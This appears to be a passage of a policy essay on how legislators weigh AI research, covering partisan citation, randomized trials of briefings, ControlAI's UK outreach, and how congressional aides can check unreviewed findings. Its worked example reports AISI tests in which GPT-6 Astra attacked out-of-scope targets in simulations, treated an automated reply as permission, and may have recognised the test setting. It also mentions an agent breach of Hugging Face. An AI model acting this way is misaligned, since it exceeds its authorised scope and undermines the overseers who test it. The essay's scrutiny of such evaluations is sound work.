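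Differing trust in scientists may partly explain why one party cites more science than the other. In a survey of about 3,500 people who work in or around government, 96 per cent of Democrats and 64 per cent of Republicans at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge. Another possibility is that scientists, who mostly vote Democratic, study the questions that interest Democrats. The project's funders included Tides Advocacy and Data for Progress, which support progressive causes, but the team has published its data and code so others can check the results.

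### Does the party divide apply to AI?

These documents date from before ChatGPT. The argument over AI also doesn't follow party lines closely. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Bernie Sanders, who caucuses with the Democrats, have both called for stricter rules. A study that sorted AI research by party could miss a sharper division between supporters and opponents of regulation.

In a follow-up, *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, Furnas and Wang (2026) calculated the overlap for each scientific field. In economics, the two sides shared about half as many papers as they would have if party made no difference. In computer science, which provides the only figure close to AI, they shared only 20 to 25 per cent as many. Furnas told Northwestern University that science seems more partisan on more political topics, so the low overlap in computer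 science is odd, since it was hardly a political topic before 2021.

Papers that both sides cited tended to be older and were less likely to be preprints. Furnas and Wang think the two sides may start citing the same paper only after evidence has accumulated. If that is right, the two sides are unlikely to both cite a new preprint about AI, and Congress may have to vote before there is a paper that both are likely to cite.

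In the earlier study, preprints made up about 1 to 2 per cent of the papers that only one party's committees cited, compared with 41.9 per cent of research citations in the comments on AI. The studies cover different subjects and years and identify preprints differently, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But a committee aide who learned her job on health or energy policy may not expect so much AI research to be unreviewed.

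Opposing sides can cite the same paper without agreeing. For example, opponents and supporters of AI rules could quote different results from the trial of 153 novices, and a citation count would make them appear to agree.

### Issue advocates and honest brokers

Tran and colleagues interpret the comments on AI using the political scientist Roger Pielke's distinction between issue advocates, who support a policy and offer evidence that narrows the choice towards it, and honest brokers, who widen the choice by presenting varied evidence and more than one policy. Congress's old Office of Technology Assessment, which recommended no policies, was close to an honest broker. ControlAI is an issue advocate, and so was Andreessen Horowitz when it campaigned against SB 1047. An advocate can be entirely honest, but legislators shouldn't expect one to make the case for the alternatives.

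Tran and colleagues conclude that civil society groups are acting as honest brokers, because they cite many sources of every kind, and that businesses are acting as issue advocates, because they cite few sources, mostly websites. This goes further than their evidence allows because, as they acknowledge, they didn't record which policies each comment supported or whether commenters agreed with the papers they cited.

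Suppose one group sends an agency 30 references, including court cases, government reports and preprints, all supporting a ban on some type of model. Another sends four references and explains the case for a ban, for licensing, for incident reports and for doing nothing. A reader who judged the groups by citation count would mistake the first for the honest broker.

Self-citation is a slightly better clue, since a commenter that relies on its own work gives the agency less to compare. But a university laboratory might cite itself because it ran the only experiment on the question. To tell advocates from brokers, someone would have to read the comments and note which policies each commenter treats as reasonable and whether it mentions the best evidence against the policy it prefers.

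### From public comments to private briefings

If four in ten research citations in public comments are to preprints, even though rivals and journalists can read those comments, briefers probably use preprints at least as freely in private. Companies that cite few sources in writing may well cite few in conversation. And if the two sides cite different papers in public documents on the same subject, they have little reason to cite the same ones when nobody from the other side is present.

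This is all guesswork, however, because comments and briefings have different purposes. Agencies have to consider the comments they receive, and they keep a public record of them, so commenters have good reason to document their evidence. Legislators have no such duty, and a speaker with 45 minutes will seldom read out references. Also, a company's lawyers or policy staff may write its comments, while a researcher who ran the tests demonstrates the model to a committee.

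The public record could also make the private evidence look better or worse than it is. It would look worse if companies save their best evidence for private sessions, especially classified ones, or if a researcher admits aloud a weakness that her employer wouldn't put in writing.

A researcher could test this without attending any briefings if a few dozen offices kept the slides and handouts that visitors left. She could compare these with the comments the same organisations sent to agencies on the same subject, though she would miss anything the visitors only said aloud.

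## Do briefings change what legislators do?

A legislator may attend a briefing, ask good questions and still vote as she would have without it. To test whether briefings make a difference, researchers can randomly choose which offices to brief, then compare what the briefed and unbriefed offices do. Researchers have run such trials in Congress, in US state legislatures and with Brazilian mayors, but none of them dealt with AI. The evidence on AI briefings comes mostly from campaigners' own records.

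### The trial in Congress

In *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (2021), Crowley, Scott and colleagues describe a 2019 trial on child and family policy that randomly split 96 congressional offices into two groups. In one group, a trained go-between asked the staff what they were working on and what evidence they needed, then introduced them to researchers who knew the subject. The researchers might write a fact sheet, speak at a briefing or review a draft bill, but they did no lobbying. The other offices received only material that was already public. The team also randomly assigned 226 researchers either to join the programme or to receive ordinary training materials on dealing with policymakers.

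Coders then read the bills the offices introduced over six months. Of 405 bills on children and families, 108 contained research language. The team reports that 23 per cent more of the matched offices introduced at least one such bill, though the two groups were equally likely to introduce child and family bills overall. Staff in the matched offices valued research 7 per cent more as a way to understand issues, but no more as a direct guide to policy or as support for a position.

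Penn State's *Connecting researchers and legislators can lead to policies that reflect scientific evidence*, a popular account by members of the team, reports this result as "23% more bills". The paper counted offices with at least one such bill, regardless of how many each office had.

The result depends on only a few offices. The paper's percentages imply that 60 of 92 offices introduced a bill with research language. If the groups were the same size, "23 per cent more" could mean about 33 offices against 27, or about 35 against 25 if the team meant percentage points. A gap of six offices could easily arise by chance, while a gap of ten is less likely to. Crowley and Scott call the difference statistically significant in *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* (Issues in Science and Technology), so they probably meant percentage points.

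Research language doesn't make a bill better. The coders looked for references to scientific findings, statistics or studies, and could count a bill that only called for a new study, but they did not judge whether the bill described the research correctly or whether its policy would work. By this measure, a bill stating that OpenAI's agents hid their actions from human supervisors would count as using research, even though the investigators of the Hugging Face breach reported something different.

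Many matched offices may have used the evidence strategically, adding it to bills they already planned. That would explain why they were no more likely to introduce a child and family bill. The survey result may reflect some substantive use, but the staff knew they had received help and may have answered out of politeness.

The trial did not measure how many bills became law. Crowley and Scott report elsewhere that behavioural health bills citing scientific evidence were over three times as likely to become law as other behavioural health bills. The citations may have contributed little to this difference, because a sponsor with skilled staff and a friendly committee chair can probably both write a well-referenced bill and get it passed.

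This briefing also involved less advocacy than most AI briefings, since staff chose the subject and the researchers did not ask for any policy. The team was testing a programme it had developed itself, but the bills are public, so anyone can check the count.

### Emails to state legislators

Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023), in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, tested a cheaper method during the Covid-19 pandemic. They sent up to 75 emails over about a year to 3,034 randomly chosen state legislators on health committees, and none to another 1,016. In each email, a researcher linked to a short fact sheet and offered to answer questions. The team then searched the legislators' social media posts about Covid for about 200 phrases, such as "data shows".

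Legislators who received the emails wrote 24 per cent more posts containing these phrases, with a plausible range of 4 to 48 per cent. The team estimates this came to 789 extra posts over 16 months, or roughly one for every four legislators. About 70 per cent of the legislators in the trial wrote no such post.

Scott and colleagues did not check whether the posts were accurate, so a post that said "data shows" counted even if the claim that followed was false. Their fact sheets summarized bodies of research, whereas emails about a single unreviewed preprint might produce just as many posts and leave constituents worse informed.

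Even careful researchers can misstate a result when they summarise it. According to the paper's abstract, the emailed legislators wrote 31 per cent fewer posts about producing or sharing new knowledge, but the ratio in the results section is 0.31, which means 69 per cent fewer.

Scott and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment that came closer to measuring what most briefers want. Legislators who received a nonpartisan technical briefing on a bill were 60 per cent more likely to support it. If 10 in 100 would have supported the bill without the briefing, about 16 would have supported it with the briefing.

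### A 45-minute session for mayors

The best evidence that a briefing can change policy comes from Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) studied 1,818 mayors at a 2016 convention. They invited about half, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers, a cheap policy that had raised payments in several trials. Between 15 and 24 months later, they asked local officials whether their municipality was sending the letters. In the uninvited group, 32 per cent of municipalities were. Attending the session raised the probability that a municipality sent them by 10 percentage points.

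Only 38 per cent of the invited mayors came, and they may have been keener on new policies than those who stayed away. The team therefore compared all the mayors it had invited with all those it hadn't, then scaled up the difference to allow for the invited mayors who didn't come. A 10-point effect on the 38 per cent who came implies a gap of about four points between the two full groups.

A briefing that convinced a US senator as thoroughly as this one convinced Brazilian mayors would be much less likely to change policy. A mayor can start sending letters on her own authority, and few people will campaign against them, whereas a senator has one vote in a hundred and a frontier AI bill has well-funded opponents.

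Hjort and colleagues also acknowledge that a recommendation without any evidence might have worked equally well. If so, listeners were persuaded because they trusted the speaker, and a trusted speaker with a mistaken finding could have had the same effect.

A separate experiment tested how 764 municipal officials respond to the evidence itself. Officials guessed how much an early childhood programme would raise test scores, then saw the result of a real trial. On average, they moved their guesses about a third of the way towards the result. About 28 per cent didn't change their guess at all, though officials had to answer in rounded numbers, which probably inflates that share.

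The officials gave more weight to large studies, but less than the difference in size justified. A trial in Colombia had 10.9 times as many participants as one in Jamaica, so under the team's assumptions, an ideally rational reader would give its result 10.9 times as much weight relative to her earlier opinion. The officials gave it only 1.8 times as much. If legislators read AI research in the same way, a small, striking experiment will have more influence relative to a large trial than its size justifies.

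### ControlAI's 125 signatures

The fullest attempt to measure the effect of AI briefings is *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (2026), which lgonza and a co-author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. By 5 May 2026, ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, and 125 British parliamentarians supported its statement on extinction risk and binding regulation. The evaluators belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded, and ControlAI commented on their draft. They disclose this and invite criticism. They conclude that ControlAI's outreach is among the most cost-effective projects for donors who take extinction from AI seriously.

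One analysis compares ControlAI's 125 parliamentary supporters with parliamentary support for eight other British campaigns. ControlAI gained about 94 supporters a year. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on leaving the EU, gained 87 in its first year or so, and Zero Hour, which supports a climate and nature bill, gained about 45 a year.

These totals count different kinds of politician. ControlAI's 125 include 32 members of the devolved legislatures and about 46 members of the House of Lords, while the People's Pledge recruited 87 MPs. ControlAI recruited about 35 MPs a year, the same as Zero Hour and less than half as many as the People's Pledge.

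The evaluators also write that ControlAI won more supporters per staff member than Zero Hour did. But they estimate that Zero Hour has one or two people working on Parliament, which gives 22 to 45 supporters per person per year, and ControlAI's figure of 31 is within that range.

ControlAI's record is still respectable, because it kept up with some of the eight campaigns, which are well-known and fairly successful. It also started without contacts, and an MP probably takes a bigger risk by signing a statement about human extinction than by joining an environmental group.

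But the comparison can't show what would have happened without the briefings, because a campaign can also grow quickly when politicians are already receptive. The evaluators say they don't know how many signatories would have come to the same view anyway. They still consider ControlAI clearly the major contributor, because the UK was the only country where so many legislators had acknowledged the extinction risk. This is some evidence of ControlAI's influence, but the UK was unusual in other ways. It had hosted an international summit on AI safety in 2023, and its government had promised binding rules for the most powerful models.

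Besides signatures, the evaluators count 20 later public statements about extinction risk, two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026, and an amendment to a cyber security bill that March. Alex Sobel, an MP who supports ControlAI, drafted the amendment with the group's help, and 11 MPs co-sponsored it. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The Commons had not considered the amendment when the evaluation came out.

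ControlAI's input on the draft is much better evidence of influence than the signatures, because it connects the group to a specific text. Sobel might have proposed something similar without ControlAI, but probably not in the same words.

### What the critics of the count said

Readers had already argued about an earlier total of 112 supporters in the comments on a ControlAI post, *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*. One commenter counted only 35 of the 650 MPs on the list. He looked up five of them and found that one, Ben Lake, had given a speech about superintelligence. For the other four, he found either nothing on AI or remarks about subjects such as deepfakes and data centres. He also noted that 33 MPs had signed a motion about the dangers of chatbots, and concluded that it isn't very hard to get 35 MPs to sign something critical of AI.

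The post's author replied that the commenter had overlooked the Lords debates. He also said policy experts had told ControlAI that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction, and that the signatures proved the experts wrong. The commenter accepted he had forgotten the debates but was unimpressed, since the Lords debate several subjects every working day. The head of a French group that does similar work found the debates impressive.

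The 112 signatures convincingly support ControlAI's reply that legislators are willing to discuss extinction, but the commenter was asking how much the signatories care. His method was right for that question, but his sample was far too small. A better study would match every MP who signed with a similar MP who didn't, and compare their speeches, questions and votes on AI before and after the signature.

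Lake's speech suggests that briefings can get research discussed in Parliament. According to the commenter, Lake talked at length about experiments by Apollo Research, whose preprint ControlAI uses in its briefings to parliamentarians.

### Has the UK recognised AI as a security threat?

*Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), published in Fortune in July 2026, reported that more than 125 UK lawmakers backed ControlAI's campaign for the government to recognise superintelligence as a threat. The government had not granted this request, though a hurried reader might think it had. Luciana Berger, the member of the House of Lords leading the campaign, named formal recognition as something she still hoped to achieve.

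The lawmakers may not even have made that request. In the statement they signed, they warned about security but asked only for binding regulation. Sobel's amendment came closer to official recognition, because it would require a minister to write a report that considers superintelligence as a security threat.

### From attention to law

The table lists the outcomes a briefer might claim, from easiest to hardest to achieve, and there is less evidence about the harder ones.

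| Outcome | What the trials found | ControlAI in the UK by May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Staff valued research 7% more for understanding issues (Crowley) | More than 160 meetings |
| Public statements | 24% more posts with research language (Scott) | 125 signatures and 20 statements on extinction risk |
| Bills introduced | No difference for child and family bills (Crowley) | One amendment, not yet considered |
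| Bill text | More offices introduced bills with research language (Crowley) | Helped draft the amendment |
| Votes | 60% more likely to support a bill, in an earlier experiment that Scott cites | None on the amendment |
| Laws and policies | Mayors 10 points more likely to adopt a cheap policy (Hjort) | None |

Briefers could truthfully report success in the first two rows for years without changing a single law.

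### Who else could take the credit

Briefings are one of several things that may influence legislators. When Ahmed interviewed Berger shortly after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Berger cited the breach as a reason for urgent action. She also welcomed the new prime minister's decision to appoint an AI minister who attends cabinet. ControlAI may have had some influence on that decision, since it had briefed the previous prime minister's office. But lgonza's evaluation found only about one documented ministerial meeting for ControlAI between late 2024 and late 2025, compared with at least 530 for the AI industry and its allies.

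The US House AI safety caucus formed in November 2026, after the breach, Jacob Coxon's public resignation from Anthropic, an election in which voters worried about AI, and months of briefings. Any of these could have prompted a member to join. ControlAI also helps constituents write to legislators, so an MP who signs after a briefing and 50 letters may have responded to either.

Party leaders and the White House can hide a briefing's effect, and they can also get legislators to act as if a briefing had persuaded them. A Republican who found a briefing convincing might still say nothing because the president opposes AI regulation. When Ted Cruz blocked Mark Warner's bill in September, any senators a briefer had persuaded could not vote for it.

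Briefers' own figures, by contrast, usually overstate the effect of briefings. ControlAI reports that about 48.5 per cent of the politicians it briefs then sign its statement. It sensibly leaves out those who already supported the campaign, but the figure still covers only politicians who agreed to a meeting, and they are probably more sympathetic than those who ignored the email. If 100 such politicians are briefed and 48 sign, but 20 of those 48 would have signed after simply reading the statement, the briefings won over 28.

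Several groups can also take credit for the same bill. If a senator hears from three organisations before she sponsors a bill, each can list it as its own achievement, and a donor who adds up their reports will count three bills. Groups that raise money on their results have little reason to correct this. But counts of signatures miss legislators who change their minds slowly, or who never sign but persuade a colleague.

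### How to test AI briefings properly

An advocacy group or research institute could run a trial at little extra cost, because it can't brief every office at once. If it wanted to reach 320 offices within a year, it could brief a randomly chosen half in the first six months and the rest afterwards, then compare the two groups just before the second round begins. If a serious AI incident happened during the trial, both groups would hear about it, so a difference between them would still be due to the briefings or to chance. The organization could leave the few committee chairs it most needs to see out of the random selection.

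The number of offices in a trial limits how small an effect it can detect. If 30 per cent of unbriefed offices would publicly support some AI safety measure in that time, and a briefing raised this to 45 per cent, a trial with 160 offices in each group would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A trial as small as the one by Crowley and colleagues could reliably detect a rise only if it was to at least about 58 per cent. Recruiting 320 offices would be ambitious in Congress, which has 535 voting members. State legislatures offer a larger pool, with more than 7,000 legislators, many of whom vote on AI bills.

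Congressional staff seem willing to take part in this kind of research. In a pilot of the same matching programme, ten congressional offices made 79 requests for evidence, according to *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*. For the surveys, researchers could adapt the questionnaire that Long, Green and colleagues gave to 80 congressional staff in *Tools for measuring federal lawmakers' use of research evidence*.

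The trial should measure whether offices understand the finding correctly, as well as what they do. Six months after a briefing about a model that escaped from a test computer, the researchers could ask the aide whether anyone had told the model to escape. They could also give the office's speeches, co-sponsorships and draft bills to coders who don't know which offices had the briefing, and have them record whether each text describes the finding correctly.

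The briefers could also give half of the briefed offices a version that spends five minutes on what the experiment left out. Comparing the two groups would show whether caveats weaken a message, as campaigners often assume, and whether aides who hear them make fewer mistakes later.

Even in a randomized trial, legislators would talk to each other, so unbriefed offices would pick up part of the message and the effect would look smaller than it was. Randomizing whole state legislatures instead of offices would reduce this problem, but would leave only 50 legislatures to compare. Companies and rival groups would also keep briefing offices in both halves of the trial, so it would measure the effect of one more briefing, not of briefings in general. The trial couldn't measure the effect on federal law, because there is only one Congress and so nothing to compare it with.

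Someone other than the briefers should assign the briefings at random and publish the results, including disappointing ones. The new House caucus would be a convenient place to start, since it already plans to arrange briefings and could randomly choose which offices outside its membership get them first.

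## How can an office check a finding that nobody has reviewed?

An aide can check in about an hour whether the claim she heard matches what the researchers found, though she can't rerun the experiment. She will need the briefer's help with some of this, so it is best to ask before he leaves.

### Questions for the first hour

1. Where is the full document? If the briefer has only a slide or a news story, the aide can't send the evidence to an expert.
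2. What did the researchers measure? Words such as "escaped" and "deceived" can cover anything from a passing thought in a model's reasoning to a completed act.
3. How many times did they run the test? A rate of 30 per cent from 20 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 15 and 50 per cent.
4. What did they compare it with? Without an older model, or a person using a search engine, the aide can't tell whether the new model has made anything worse.
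5. Which safeguards were on? The answer shows whether the result describes the product that customers use or the model underneath it.
6. Who ran the test, and who paid for it? A company may have chosen which results to publish, and two reports may share a funder.
7. What does the briefer want the office to do? A sound finding can come with a remedy that doesn't fit it, as when Anthropic answered false accounts with chip controls.
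8. Who disagrees, and why? A briefer who can't name a single critic has probably not looked for one.

### One figure, checked

On 28 September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, which it had examined before release. Astra attacked targets outside the scope of its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, without being asked to. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

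The original is easy to find on AISI's blog, where it is titled "GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations". (A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they rely on.) The news headline leaves out the simulation and adds that Astra had been "told not to". That addition seems to describe different runs from those that produced the 29.2 per cent figure. AISI later rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local parts of the environment were in scope, and Astra then attacked "occasionally". An aide who combined the headline with the figure would tell her senator that Astra disobeyed a clear instruction about three times in ten.

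The 29.2 per cent rate also depends on how the test was run. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. The two older models never asked. The rate therefore partly measures what Astra does when no human answers, and might be lower where someone is there to refuse. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, an Italian report, adds that AISI had first given the model a summary of earlier failed attempts. Many users would never put a model in that position, but an agent on a long task could easily get there by itself.

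Help Net Security gives the percentages without the number of runs, but an aide can work out a minimum. If both models had the same number of runs, the smallest number that produces 29.2 and 6.3 per cent is 48, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. With 48 runs each, Astra's true rate could plausibly be from 18 to 43 per cent and Sol's from 2 to 17 per cent, but a gap as large as the one reported would still be very unlikely to arise by chance. The gap between Sol and GPT-5.5 would be much less certain, because a model that attacks in 5 per cent of runs could complete 48 without attacking. AISI may have done far more than 48 runs, so the aide should ask for the real number.

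AISI is a government body and doesn't sell models, which makes it a better source on Astra than OpenAI or a rival developer. But it depends on developers voluntarily giving it unreleased models, and an outsider can't repeat the test on the same version with the same safeguards turned off.

The answer to the last question is the most useful, because OpenAI had reported nearly the opposite. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, its monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. The security company Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts as 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol, or roughly 6 and 13 in every 10,000 tasks. But Astra got more flags than Sol for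 searching for credentials.

Both comparisons could be right. OpenAI averaged over a large number of coding tasks, while AISI used what it knew of past incidents to look for a particular failure. A model can behave better on most tasks and worse in a rare situation that encourages misbehaviour. An OpenAI lobbyist and a campaigner could both be telling a senator the truth when one says serious misbehaviour has halved and the other says attacks have more than quadrupled.

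The test set-up can change such rates a great deal. The software company MindStudio reports on its blog that Astra took unauthorised actions in 60 of 499 simulated runs in one configuration and in 2 of 500 in a later one. The blog is a weak source, and an aide would need to ask whether the model or the test had changed. If it was the test, a headline could accurately give the same model's rate as 12 per cent or 0.4 per cent.

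### What happens when a condition drops out

The full claim is that in simulations with its cyber safeguards off, a pre-release GPT-6 Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A summary could leave out any of these conditions and still sound complete.

| Missing condition | What remains | What a listener may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
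| "Simulated" | With its safeguards off, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for Sol | Astra attacked real organisations |
| "Safeguards off" | In simulations, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for Sol | The product on sale behaves like this |
| The comparison | In simulations with its safeguards off, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs | AI models have always done this, or Astra is the first that ever did |

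It is especially easy to leave out the simulation here because AISI had also disclosed a real incident. AI agents acted against real people and organisations while AISI was comparing two simulated networks, on which it tested seven models over 122 runs. AISI's follow-up in October examined why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had pursued a supply-chain attack. A speechwriter who confused the incident with the follow-up could accuse the wrong company of attacking real people.

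Despite these conditions, AISI thought it "possible" that Astra could attempt the same thing outside a simulation. Its main worry about the result was that Astra may have noticed signs that its surroundings weren't real. That could have made Astra more reckless, because nothing was at stake, or more careful, because it suspected a test. OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour, but a test with the classifiers off can't show how often those safeguards would succeed.

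### Who else could check it

By questioning a briefer for an hour, an office can learn whether they reported a test accurately. It needs an expert to judge whether the test was a good one, and Congress has, or could create, several ways to get that help.

| Remedy | Cost | Speed | Main limit on independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Research Service request | Free to the office | Days for a summary | Few outside pressures, but it depends on what others have published |
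| Government Accountability Office study | Free to the office, but places are scarce | Months or more | Few outside pressures |
| Revived technology assessment office | $6 million in the 2019 proposal | A year or more for a full study | A new majority can close it |
| Stanford boot camp | Three days of an aide's time | Once a year | Speakers' and organisers' own interests |
| NeurIPS consensus statements | Mostly researchers' time | Probably a year or more | Industry funds much of the conference |
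| Rapid expert review | Perhaps $1,800 a finding | About two days | Experts' employers and funders |
| Disclosure at briefings | Almost nothing | Immediate | Relies on the briefer's honesty |

Congress's research bodies work best on narrow requests. The Congressional Research Service wouldn't test Astra, but it could list the published tests of whether AI agents stay within their instructions and describe the conditions of each. An aide could then see in an afternoon that AISI and OpenAI got different results.

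The US government can test models itself through the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a part of the Commerce Department that evaluates new models before release. But in June administration officials told the center to stop publishing its assessments while they put an executive order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

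In November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. AP relied on two unnamed former officials, and the White House didn't answer its specific questions. The account is fairly credible because in October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had relayed a similar report from The Information, which cited a serving White House official. He said three senior officials were being moved closer to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

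Critics cited by AP fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. It needs the money, since it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. It also has no permanent director. AP doesn't report that anyone has changed a finding. For a congressional aide, the halt to publication is the more serious problem, because without published results she can't check what the White House tells her or what the centre says in a private briefing.

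OpenAI has lobbied to protect the centre and increase its funding. That may be public-spirited, but a developer might also prefer a civilian tester it knows to security agencies that could delay its products.

Congress built up its own analysts in the 1970s because it no longer trusted agencies under the president's control. The same concern is the best argument for reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress closed in 1995. A revived office could ask AISI for the transcripts and tell both parties what it found. However, in 2019 the National Academy of Public Administration, which Congress had asked to study the matter, recommended strengthening the existing research bodies and adding a small office for a science adviser instead. That would cost less and face less opposition. For AI findings, which option Congress picks matters less than whether it hires a few people who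 can read a test log within a week.

### Training and consensus

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI teaches congressional staff instead of checking findings for them. Its programme, *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists 15 sessions for staffers between 10 and 12 August, on subjects such as chips, health care, energy, national security and AI agents. One hour-long session was devoted to reducing risk. The speakers at another, on governance, included Deborah Raji, a critic of Washington's focus on speculative harms.

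Industry was well represented at the more prominent events. The speakers at the second night's dinner were Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia; Fei-Fei Li, who runs an AI company and teaches at Stanford; and Condoleezza Rice, a director of the software company C3.ai. John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, spoke at the closing event. The conveners used their welcome note to call for sustained investment in academic research, arguing that American leadership in AI requires it. They may be right, though Stanford would be among the first to benefit.

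Congressional rules require staff to disclose the sponsor and cost of privately paid travel, so if an outside body paid for the trip, a colleague can look up which one. The boot camp probably helps staff check claims mainly by introducing them to experts they can call later. An aide who met a specialist in robust AI in August could have called him about Astra in September.

Rishi Bommasani, one of the governance speakers, has proposed a more ambitious remedy. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) distinguishes between producing evidence, pulling it together and establishing what scientists agree on. Bommasani thinks AI research produces plenty of evidence, and he credits the International Scientific Report on AI, by 96 experts, with pulling it together well. Nobody establishes what scientists agree on, and he wants the NeurIPS conference, which drew more than 16,000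 people in 2024, to do it.

His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Governments and other organisations nominate experts, who argue in working groups until they agree, without voting. Where they can't agree, they describe their uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical probabilities, and the report records dissent. A senator could use such a statement to see whether a briefer's view was mainstream or unusual.

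The climate panel has produced six assessments in 37 years, so a similar NeurIPS process would probably be too slow to assess a system card released last week. It could settle questions that stay relevant for longer, such as how well tests with safeguards off predict behaviour in ordinary use. But researchers may not agree enough to say anything useful. The two committees in the conference's 2014 experiment often disagreed, although months of discussion might produce more agreement than separate votes did. Bommasani acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on industry money and thinks it can manage this as it manages conflicts of interest in reviewing papers. That may be optimistic, because a statement that affected regulation would be worth far more to a company than one accepted paper.

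### Faster and cheaper remedies

A committee or the new House caucus could keep a list of experts willing to read a finding at short notice. If three of them each spent four hours on a document at $150 an hour, the office would pay $1,800 and learn within about two days whether the method was sound and which conditions the briefer had left out. The reviewers should write separately, so that the most senior one doesn't decide the answer for all three, and should list their funders. At least one should be known to doubt this kind of claim. The reviewers couldn't repeat a test on a private model, but they could say what evidence they would need before believing the result.

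Asking briefers for a disclosure statement takes even less effort. House committees already make non-government witnesses at public hearings disclose federal grants and payments from foreign governments. A legislator could ask people who give private briefings for half a page stating who paid for the research, who paid for the visit, what they want from Congress and whether they have asked for it in public. The answers would help an aide decide what to check most closely, though not whether the finding was true, and would give the office a record of what the briefer requested. Companies with trade secrets might object to handing over their slides, but they would have little reason to object to stating their own policy request.

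Disclosure and rapid review would have been most useful to an office that heard the Astra figure in September, because both could have been finished before the senator's next speech. The slower remedies would be more useful for deciding what the law should be.

### A briefing note that can survive the questions

A researcher who wants legislators to quote her correctly should write the sentence she expects them to repeat and include the conditions in it. A caveat in the next paragraph will be lost when someone copies the figure into a speech. Her note should give the number of runs beside every percentage, state the model's instructions, and link to the full document. It should also include the date and version of the model. OpenAI revised its Astra system card on three days in September, correcting some health results and expanding its discussion of what its alignment tests could not establish,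 so two aides could have read different text under the same title.

AISI gave a good example of the harder part in December, when GPT-6 Astra and a newer version broke into a well-defended simulated company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the limits AISI published with the result. Safeguards were off, no human defenders were responding, and the network was smaller and simpler than most real ones. AISI also disclosed that a mistake in its set-up had given the models a better starting position than intended. Disclosing the mistake makes the rest of the report easier to trust, and critics can't later present it as their own discovery.

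The two models succeeded in every "completed" run, but an aide should still ask how many runs didn't finish, and why.

The researcher should name her funders and her policy request, and explain which part of the request the evidence supports. For Astra, the simulation is decent evidence for monitoring AI agents and testing them before release, but it provides little evidence about whether a ban would work. She should also name the best critic of her result and say how to reach him. With the AISI figure, for example, she would tell the office about OpenAI's 54,000 tasks before OpenAI's lobbyist did.
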